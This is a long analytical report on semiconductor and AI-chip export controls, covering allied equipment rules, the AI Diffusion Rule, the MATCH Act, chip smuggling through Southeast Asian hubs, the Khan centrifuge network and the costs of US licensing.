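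Separate national lists left gaps inside the EU, because a machine that needed an export licence in Spain might not need one in a member state without the same control. In September 2025 the EU updated its common control list, adding quantum computers, advanced computing chips and several kinds of chipmaking equipment for all 27 members. The update took effect that November. Each government still decides its own licence applications, and the list does not name China.

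The workaround removes Russia's veto, but leaves governments without a common timetable. None has to take part, and those that do may adopt the same entry a year or more apart.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment but never published its terms. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their planned controls in March.

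The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. ASML has never shipped one to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new Dutch rules covered the next best type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use light of a longer wavelength and shine it through a layer of water, which lets them print finer patterns than they could without the water.

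| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| **Equipment** | The more advanced immersion DUV machines; some machines for depositing thin layers on a chip | 23 types, for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and testing |
| **Legal basis** | A public-security clause in the EU's dual-use regulation | The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 |
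| **Named target** | None | None, but simpler licences for 42 friendly countries and regions |

In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both imposed controls on items outside the Wassenaar lists, and neither needed a new law to do so. This contradicts the claim in CSIS's 2026 commentary *New Momentum, Old Problems* that the two countries cannot control such items.

The Dutch and Japanese rules were narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, described three gaps to the Senate in February 2023. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese factories, which Americans could not do. Neither country would restrict particular Chinese chip companies, as the US Entity List does. Dutch and Japanese companies could also keep supplying Chinese firms that were trying to build their own chipmaking machines. The United States also normally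 refused licences for controlled sales to China, while Reuters reported that Japan would not refuse them by default.

Japan already knew how easily companies could get around a list of controlled exports. In July 2019 it began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR).

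The Dutch rules grew stricter under American pressure. The 2023 rules covered immersion machines that could line up one layer of a chip with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over less precise machines, up to 2.4 nanometres, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. It did so by setting the de minimis limit for them at zero. Two older ASML models fell into this range. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for them, and this rule replaced the American one. The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

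In 2024 the Dutch government regained the licensing decision for certain machines by restricting them itself. Ministers could therefore present the change as a recovery of national control, although the United States had decided which machines were at issue.

### Gaps between the rules, and Chinese stockpiling

Chinese companies had months of warning before the allied rules took effect.

| Control | United States | Ally | Gap |
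|---|---|---|---|
| First broad equipment rules | October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | 9½ months |
| First broad equipment rules | October 2022 | Netherlands, September 2023 | Almost 11 months |
| Two older ASML immersion models | November 2023 | Netherlands, September 2024 | About 10 months, with the US rule in force meanwhile |
| Servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories | October 2022 | No general Dutch or Japanese ban | More than four years so far |

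China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up 72 per cent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data that CSIS cites. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. The Dutch rule did not immediately end the rush to buy, because ASML held licences to ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of the year.

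Some of these purchases would have happened anyway. Chinese companies were building many factories for older kinds of chips, and ASML said it was catching up on orders from earlier years. But the rush just before the rules took effect suggests that the warning also influenced buying. Machines that arrived in 2023 can keep making chips for many years with maintenance.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's main contribution has been TSMC's compliance with American rules, but its government also restricts trade with China. It requires approval for chip investments there and limits how far its citizens and companies can help the Chinese chip industry. In early 2025 CSIS wrote that US allies had no China-wide controls on advanced chips, with Taiwan a partial exception. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted foreign companies, so Taiwanese exporters of controlled goods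 now need a licence to supply either. This brought Taiwan's controls closer to the American Entity List than Dutch or Japanese controls had come in 2023.

South Korea has a different problem, because its two big memory companies make a large share of their chips in China. Samsung has a plant in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has plants in Wuxi and Dalian. The October 2022 rules would have cut these factories off from new American equipment, so the United States gave both companies a one-year waiver, which it made indefinite in October 2023.

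In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year. It then granted approvals for 2026 only, and treated TSMC's plant in Nanjing the same way. The companies can keep their Chinese factories running but need new approvals for 2027. The indefinite waiver let them plan several years ahead, whereas yearly approvals give the United States a regular chance to ask for something in return.

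South Korea has its own law against leaks of industrial technology, which it has used to stop companies from transferring know-how to China. But it had not matched the American equipment controls when the United States widened the FDPR in December 2024, and its exporters were worse off as a result.

### Exemptions for countries with equivalent controls

The December 2024 rules let the United States control exports of advanced chipmaking machines from almost any country, but exempted more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. Under the exemption, a Dutch company that wants to ship a listed machine to China applies to its own government for a licence. A South Korean company may also need a US licence. According to CSIS, South Korea could gain an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls.

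The United States also offers easier access to its own exports. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which lets American companies send certain quantum, chipmaking and other advanced items without individual licences to countries that control the same items. BIS judges eligibility item by item, so a country that has adopted only some of the controls qualifies only for those items.

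Both offers give a government a reason to write the rule itself. If it refuses, its companies may be subject to the FDPR anyway. An ally is therefore often choosing which government will license sales to China, more than whether those sales need a licence. The choice matters because the Dutch government might approve a sale that the United States would refuse.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers

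In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered AI chips rather than the machines that make them, and it divided countries into three tiers. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips or computing power through other countries, and to steer large data centres towards the United States and its closest partners.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
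|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit |
| **Middle** | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India | A national limit through 2027, with exceptions |
| **Bottom** | China, Russia, other states under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

The basic limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP, equal to about 49,900 Nvidia H200s. A buyer could also get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without counting against the country's limit. That would be a useful cluster for a university, but slightly smaller than the one DeepSeek used to train V3. Companies that met strict security conditions could apply for more, and a government that aligned its policies with the United States could have its national limit doubled.

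The tiers offended governments that considered themselves allies. Ten EU members were in the top tier and seventeen were in the middle, although all belong to a single market in which goods are meant to move freely. Poland, a NATO member, protested. The European Commission said it was in America's interest for the whole EU to buy AI chips without limits. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness because customers who could not get enough American chips might turn to other suppliers.

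Some countries were better than others at stopping diversion, which was a reason to treat them differently, but the tiers were a crude measure of this. A careful data centre in Poland faced a national limit that did not apply to a careless one in a top-tier country. The United States had also set the tiers without negotiating with the countries concerned, so few governments had a reason to defend the rule once a new president took office.

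On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The Trump administration has preferred to promote exports of American AI systems and to bargain with individual governments.

### The MATCH Act's deadline

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act returns to chipmaking equipment. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, sets out the procedure:

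- Within 60 days of the law's enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment that China cannot match and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
- Their diplomats ask allies that make such equipment to stop selling it to China, and to refuse sales and servicing for the listed factories.
- By day 150, the departments certify for each ally whether it has adopted controls with "the same practical effect".
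- If an ally has not, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to that country's equipment. It can use the FDPR, or restrict the American components inside the machines.

The departments can postpone the certification once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps. If the ally adopts equivalent controls later, the United States can lift its own, but it must restore them if the ally stops maintaining equivalent controls. The Senate bill's ban on sales to all of China exempts existing foreign-owned factories, so it should not affect the South Korean plants.

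The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time than the Senate version. They would have 240 days, with a possible extension of 60, and the law would expire after five years. The sponsor offered this text after an earlier draft alarmed the industry. If the Senate version became law on 1 January 2027, the deadline would fall on 31 May, or on 29 August with the full extension. Under the House version, it would fall on 29 August, or on 28 October with the full extension.

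Any deadline also gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. If their monthly purchases rose by about $1 billion, as they did in June and July 2023, they would buy roughly $5 billion of extra equipment in 150 days. Both texts require officials who want an extension to explain how they are preventing stockpiling.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April 2026. Supporters then sought to attach the bill to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. His was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The version under discussion kept the 150 days but would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning such servicing outright.

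The bill's place was still uncertain a few days later. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time.

### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to end an arrangement in which American companies give up Chinese business and allied companies keep it. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot service machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, toolmakers keep full-time staff at Chinese plants to calibrate the machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

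ChinaTalk also gives reasons for doubt. Most of the engineers who do the work are Chinese, and they could stay and work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be harder to replace, but China has a growing supply of its own, including lasers for lithography machines. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already almost good enough for advanced chips. China is much further behind in lithography, so the bill would probably do the most damage there.

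The MATCH Act's sponsors also want to bind future presidents. BIS can now relax most equipment controls by changing a regulation, perhaps as part of a trade deal with China. The act would write minimum controls into law and make allied governments less likely to suspect that the United States will drop a control after they have made sacrifices to adopt it.

Supporters of the MATCH Act also reject the comparison with the 1982 pipeline sanctions. ChinaTalk points out that the allies have been negotiating over chip equipment for years, whereas President Reagan's order surprised them. It adds that the pipeline affected Europe's energy supply, while the act threatens the income of particular companies. European governments would dispute this second distinction, because the company most at risk is Europe's most valuable listed firm.

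### Dutch, French and EU objections

The Dutch government shares the aim of keeping the most advanced equipment from China's armed forces, but insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies may sell. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told the US commerce secretary and Congress this in June 2026. Stanciuc reports that in November the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners".

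The restrictions put a large part of ASML's business at risk. Chinese customers provided €9.52 billion of its sales in 2025, or 29.1 per cent, according to Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML expects that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. This is close to everything ASML sold in China in 2025, so it is better read as an upper limit than a forecast. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has also argued that the restrictions would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster.

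European officials fear Chinese retaliation, too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortage of simple chips stopped production at Honda plants in Mexico. CSIS warns that the MATCH Act could expose the Netherlands to more such retaliation. It also notes that BIS would have 150 days to reach new agreements but has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier ones.

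Sefcovic, the EU's trade chief, said that European controls were effective and that "there is no leakage". He and the bill's American sponsors may be judging the same facts differently. When ASML engineers repair a machine in a Chinese factory with Dutch approval, the Dutch system is working as intended, but the sponsors see the repair as a gap in the controls.

French President Emmanuel Macron said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said all EU instruments remained available, but that France would not "react impulsively".

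### What Europe could do

The Dutch government first wants the bill removed from the defence act, and Sjoerdsma planned two days of talks in Washington from 9 December. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that he will ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it passes anyway. The White House might be somewhat sympathetic, because it has been trying to stabilise relations with China. Officials could also interpret "the same practical effect" loosely and certify an ally whose rules were somewhat weaker than US rules, but they would have to defend that decision to Congress.

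The Netherlands could also tighten its own rules enough to avoid the American ones, as it did in 2024. It would then make the licensing decisions itself, but would probably lose most of the sales. Stan notes that the Dutch government criticised American restrictions in 2023 and still introduced its own that year, so Congress has some reason to expect the same result again.

Confronting the United States would be harder. The EU could add the American rules to its 1996 blocking law and forbid ASML to obey them. But such a law does not stop the United States from withholding supplies, as John Brown found in 1982, and ASML relies on American components, including light sources that its own subsidiary makes in California.

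The EU's strongest tool is its anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that lets it retaliate with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change a member's policy. The Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, and governments then have about two months to decide by qualified majority whether coercion occurred. If the EU waited for the MATCH Act to become law, the 150-day deadline could pass before it was ready to respond. However, the instrument also covers threats, so the EU could start investigating while the bill is still before Congress.

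## Transshipment hubs and uneven national enforcement

The Dutch and Japanese governments can license chipmaking machines because their own companies make them. Other controlled goods pass through countries that neither made them nor intend to use them. Singapore, Malaysia and Dubai in the United Arab Emirates have built large businesses on this trade. Their fast ports and light paperwork attract honest traders but also suit buyers who want to hide. Transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country, is usually legal. It becomes diversion when the goods go on to someone the original supplier or its government would have refused.

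### How a shipment changes hands

Police reports and court papers describe much the same steps in different cases. The real buyer has another company place the order. This front company, which may exist only on paper or be an established business, gives the supplier an end-user statement saying who will use the goods and where. In *Nvidia chips case*, Chua (2026) reports that Singaporean prosecutors say executives of the Aperia Group, a local technology business, told the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. If the statement is false, the supplier may ship the goods without a licence that the real user or location would have required.

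The goods may next enter a free zone, where traders can store and repack them without paying import duty. Customs officers have little tax to collect there, so they have less reason to inspect a shipment. New shipping papers can also name a different recipient.

Smugglers may also relabel the goods. In a case made public in December 2025, US prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels on processors with those of an invented brand. On the last leg, the re-export, a new seller sends the goods to the real buyer. To an official who sees only the first leg, the transaction looks like a lawful sale to a permitted country.

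### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

A. Q. Khan, whose purchases for Pakistan had led Britain to control inverter exports, later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. The fullest official account of his Malaysian supplier is a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). It relies heavily on the word of B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who arranged shipments for Khan.

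Tahir met Khan through contracts to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. He told the police that in 1994 or 1995 he had sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai. An Iranian paid about $3 million for them in cash, carried in two briefcases.

Libya asked Khan for centrifuges in 1997. In 2001 Tahir offered an order for parts to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff, and said the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, joined the factory as a consultant the next year. He took back his drawings when each part was finished and erased the copies on the company's computers. SCOPE's staff accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

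SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company and made 14 types of component. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million. Factory records show four shipments to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. A delivery note from August 2002 named another Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, but the goods went to a third, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, on Tinner's instructions.

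Tahir sent parts on from Dubai aboard the BBC China, a German-owned ship. On 4 October 2003 the authorities in the Italian port of Taranto removed five containers bound for Libya. The parts listed in the police report total 25,442 and were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. They include 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which suggests the cargo was meant for about that many centrifuges. It contained no rotors, the fast-spinning parts that are hardest to make.

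The seizure did not catch everything. Tahir claimed that the same ship had carried Turkish equipment for Libya's centrifuge workshop, which got through, and that he had sent electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks later.

### Which acts were legal

| Act | Place | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the aluminium | Singapore | The grades were weaker than those on the NSG's dual-use list |
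| Making and exporting the parts | Malaysia | The police found no Malaysian law that covered them |
| Sending the parts on to Libya | Dubai | The Emirates had no general export control law |
| Helping to supply Libya's centrifuge programme | Germany and Switzerland | Illegal; courts later convicted the German engineer Gotthard Lerch, Tinner, and Tinner's father and brother |

The Malaysian police also argued that SCOPE could not have broken the NPT because the treaty does not control equipment such as centrifuge components. This is doubtful, because Malaysia was a party to the treaty and the Zangger Committee had long read the treaty's export clause as covering such components. The suppliers' trigger lists name molecular pumps for centrifuges. But Malaysia belonged to neither supplier group and had not put their lists into its law. A German factory would have needed a licence to export the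 same pumps.

A control list alone might not have stopped the shipments. Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the parts said they could fit many industrial machines. A customs officer who did not know about Khan's network would have had little reason to suspect the boxes.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported at the time that the prime minister's son was the biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, which is a reason for some caution about that conclusion. Malaysia later detained Tahir without trial under its internal security law. The government was preparing to release him in June 2008 but would keep him under watch, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

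### Resolution 1540 and the new export laws

The UN Security Council responded to the Khan affair on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member and so covers the hubs that the supplier groups had left out. It requires states to control the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to punish violations.

The Council required "appropriate effective" controls and called on states to develop national control lists where necessary, but it did not write a list of its own. A committee collects reports and arranges help for governments that ask for it, but it cannot penalise a state with a weak law. Some governments objected that fifteen Council members were legislating for the rest of the world.

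The United States helped prompt the Emirates to adopt their first general export control law in August 2007. In February that year, BIS had proposed stricter licensing for "destinations of diversion concern", and many observers expected the Emirates to be on the list. The Emirates replaced the law in 2021.

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, shortly before the prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington. The Act covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering (arranging deals between other countries). Its control list follows the EU's, which includes the NSG's items. Malaysia therefore adopted the suppliers' list but has no vote on its contents. A Malaysian company would now need a permit to export SCOPE's molecular pumps.

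The timing suggests American pressure did at least as much as the resolution to produce both laws. But the resolution made that pressure easier to accept, because governments could say they were meeting a UN obligation.

### Estimates of AI chip smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips that reach China illegally. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. They used public evidence about smugglers, resellers and buyers. Their range is wide because reported cases do not show how many others went unnoticed. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the median would be worth $3.5 billion.

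The Financial Times used a narrower method in July 2025, drawing on sales contracts, company records and interviews. It found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the previous three months. Because the figure covers such a short period, it cannot simply be multiplied into an annual total. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had said in May that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. A guilty plea in Texas that October made his claim much harder to defend.

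Two other figures could be mistaken for estimates of smuggling. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, while only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Most of the difference is chips that companies pay for through Singapore but that go straight to another country, often legally. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg calculation that affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. That is the total they bought, and it does not show how much of it, if any, went to China.

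### Prosecutions in the United States and Singapore

The main cases give a firmer picture of methods than of scale. Most of the entries below are allegations.

| Case | Alleged or admitted conduct | Value or quantity | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| California company ALX Solutions | Sent chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
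| Florida group | Used a property company as a front and shipped through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 Nvidia A100s delivered; later shipments stopped | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Texas company Hao Global | Exported or tried to export Nvidia chips using false shipping papers | At least $160 million | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Super Micro co-founder and two others | Sold servers to a Southeast Asian company that sent many of them on to China | At least $510 million in a few weeks of 2025 | Charged, March 2026 |
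| Aperia Group and others, Singapore | Lied to suppliers about who would use the servers | About $390 million in the first charges | Five people and six companies charged by November 2026 |

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors said the men had filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Inspectors need to check serial numbers or switch the machines on to know what they are, because counting boxes only confirms that something is there.

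The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip. Chua reported that by July 2026 the police had barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The first four defendants had not yet entered pleas, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). In November a fifth person faced 41 charges over 917 servers that two companies had allegedly acquired from an Aperia company. The charges allege that the person consented to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common design, the servers contained 7,336 chips, about 5 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024.

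Prosecutors in the Singapore cases have to prove that the defendants deceived their suppliers or handled the proceeds, not that they broke US export rules. If a buyer had openly told Dell that the servers were going to China, the fraud charges would have no basis, but Dell would have had to refuse the sale or seek a licence. Singapore's fraud law therefore supports the American rule indirectly, by punishing buyers who lie in answer to a supplier's questions.

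The United States can act on less evidence than a criminal court needs. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the US government cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had occurred. One of the seven belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. American officials had checked goods and documents at Megaspeed, with Singapore's help, in June 2025, 17 months before the listing, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that same month.

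### Malaysia's permit rule of 2025

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance US-origin AI chips. The legal basis was the catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act, which requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the item will be misused.

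The permit requirement addressed an American concern through Malaysian law. It gave Malaysian officers the authority to stop shipments at their border, which American officials cannot do. But it covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. A company importing chips for a local data centre does not need a permit, so the rule does not give the government a register of the chips in the country.

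### The licence requirement for five countries

In November 2026 the United States began checking chip shipments at an earlier stage. The rule that restricted remote access to AI chips also requires a US licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS explained that the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also restored older licence requirements that cover the Emirates, so they did not need to be among the five.

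If a Malaysian company orders 1,000 H200s for a data centre in Johor, the exporter now needs a US licence, even if all the data centre's customers are Malaysian. If the company later sells 100 of the chips to another Malaysian business, that sale also needs a licence. An American cloud company in Johor can receive the same chips without a licence, because the rule exempts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The exporter only has to report the transaction.

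The exemption protects American investment in the region and reduces the number of applications. It is also based on the assumption that an American parent makes diversion less likely. That is probably true of a large cloud company that could lose its reputation and its home market, but Hao Global was also an American company. The reporting requirement gives officials a chance to notice when an unknown company suddenly buys thousands of chips.

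The rule took effect three days after its release, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already in transit. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Countries that tolerate evasion risk a lower status in the US export control system, and companies and individuals involved in it could be added to the Entity List.

### Singapore's and Malaysia's reactions

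Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reported that Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials. On 17 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong clarified that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against companies that use it to get around them and can help American officials carry out checks. Wong thought Singapore could manage a fall in transshipment. He was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore itself, Tham reported. Singapore and the United States agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access".

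Malaysia has more at stake in its data centres, which have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked the United States to explain the licensing requirements and promised to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it did (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day a deputy minister said the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

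By 1 December Johari was telling parliament that his officials could not do what the United States wanted. He asked how Malaysia could enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list of the importers (quoted in AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia could accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. It would not accept terms that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Neither condition matches the November rule, which concerns advanced chips sent to Malaysia or transferred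 there, so Anwar seems to have been describing wider trade negotiations. His answer still matters for enforcement, because Malaysia is less likely to help enforce a rule that it comes to see as a demand to exclude China.

### Malaysia under both designs

Malaysia's experience shows where each design depends on the hub.

| | Centrifuge parts, 2002–2003 | AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside rule** | Suppliers' trigger lists | US licence requirement |
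| **Did it bind companies in Malaysia?** | No, because Malaysia had not adopted the lists | Yes, under US law |
| **Malaysian law** | None that covered the parts | Permit for exports, transshipment and transit |
| **What officials lacked** | A legal power and knowledge of the network | Records of who imports the chips |

In 2003 the suppliers' lists already covered the right parts, but a Malaysian factory could export them without permission. Malaysia fixed that problem by adopting a list in 2010, seven years after the seizure. Any country that never adopts the list leaves the same gap, however good the list is.

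The American rule did not need Malaysia's approval and covered companies there within days. But the threat of losing American supplies works best against companies that plan to stay in business, and does little to deter a front company that can close after a few shipments. Stopping a front company's cargo at the port requires knowing which container to inspect, and only Malaysian officers can inspect it.

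Under both designs, other governments also kept information from the hub. The NSG's members send denial notices to one another, so Malaysia would not automatically learn that a member had refused the same buyer. American and British officials gave Malaysian police intelligence about SCOPE on 10 November 2003, five weeks after the seizure in Italy. In their report, the police responded by endorsing work through the IAEA and rejecting a "unilateral approach" in which only certain countries control investigations.

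The new US licence requirement may eventually produce the records that Johari asked for. Exporters will have to name their Malaysian customers in licence applications, or report those with American parent companies. The United States would then know about most lawful imports, but US law generally keeps licence applications confidential unless officials decide disclosure is in the national interest. Malaysian customs officers would need at least some of the customers' names to check against the papers for outgoing cargo.

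## Designing out US parts and technology

A manufacturer can legally avoid US controls by leaving American parts out of its products, unlike a front company, which evades them by hiding where goods are going. Customers for nuclear fuel could similarly avoid US consent rights by buying enriched uranium elsewhere. European satellite makers tried to do without American parts in the 2000s, and Chinese chipmakers are now replacing American tools. Chip companies in allied countries have some of the same reasons to avoid American technology, but there is less evidence that they have done so.

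### Why a buyer pays more

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a European satellite builder can buy a component from an American company for $1 million or from a European one for $1.25 million. The American part needs a US licence, which takes six months, and each month of waiting costs the builder $40,000. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the United States will refuse the licence, in which case the builder must spend $10 million on a redesign.

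| | American part | European part |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Cost of waiting | $240,000 | $0 |
| Expected cost of a refusal | $100,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1,340,000** | **$1,250,000** |

The builder saves $90,000 overall by choosing the higher-priced part. Even if approval were certain, the American part would be only $10,000 cheaper overall, so approving almost every application helps exporters little if the approvals are slow.

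Real companies describe the same calculation. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), one American supplier reported that foreign buyers were "willing to pay a higher price" to avoid US restrictions. Another had to tell surprised customers to expect an extra six months for a licence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the US government refused fewer than 1 per cent of licence applications under its arms export rules between 2003 and 2006. Space companies still reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to those rules, mainly because of long processing times.

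### The 1987 survey

American exporters had complained of this well before the satellite dispute. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of the 1987 study of COCOM-era controls, surveyed 170 companies about the year to May 1986. Of these, 52 per cent had lost sales mainly because of export controls, and 26 per cent had seen customers in non-communist countries turn down deals. Existing customers had told 38 per cent of the companies that they would prefer non-US suppliers.

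The last figure measures what customers said they wanted, so it does not show how many left. Companies seldom kept records of lost sales, and buyers rarely explained their choices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the study found that controls were "not a leading cause" of the decline in American high-technology trade, although it also found a trend in Europe towards buying elsewhere.

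The survey also shows why average licence times can mislead. The Commerce Department reported an average of 27 days, but the companies reported 54, counting from when they posted the application to when they received the answer. About 5 per cent of cases took more than 100 days, and a customer with a production schedule has to plan for these slow cases as well as the average. One application, to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe, took 910 days. During that time, a German competitor sold several similar instruments in the Soviet bloc.

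### One part controls the whole satellite

In 1996 the United States moved commercial communications satellites from its munitions list to the more flexible dual-use rules. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, failed at launch. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation, and the US Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure. Members of Congress feared that such help would improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 Congress passed a law that returned satellites and their parts to the munitions list in March 1999.

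Satellites then came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for arms exports. These rules have no de minimis threshold, so a foreign satellite containing a single American part from the munitions list needed US permission for every re-export. US law also prohibited sending munitions items to China. The Departments of Defense and State reported in *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that no other country with a space industry treated all commercial satellites as munitions.

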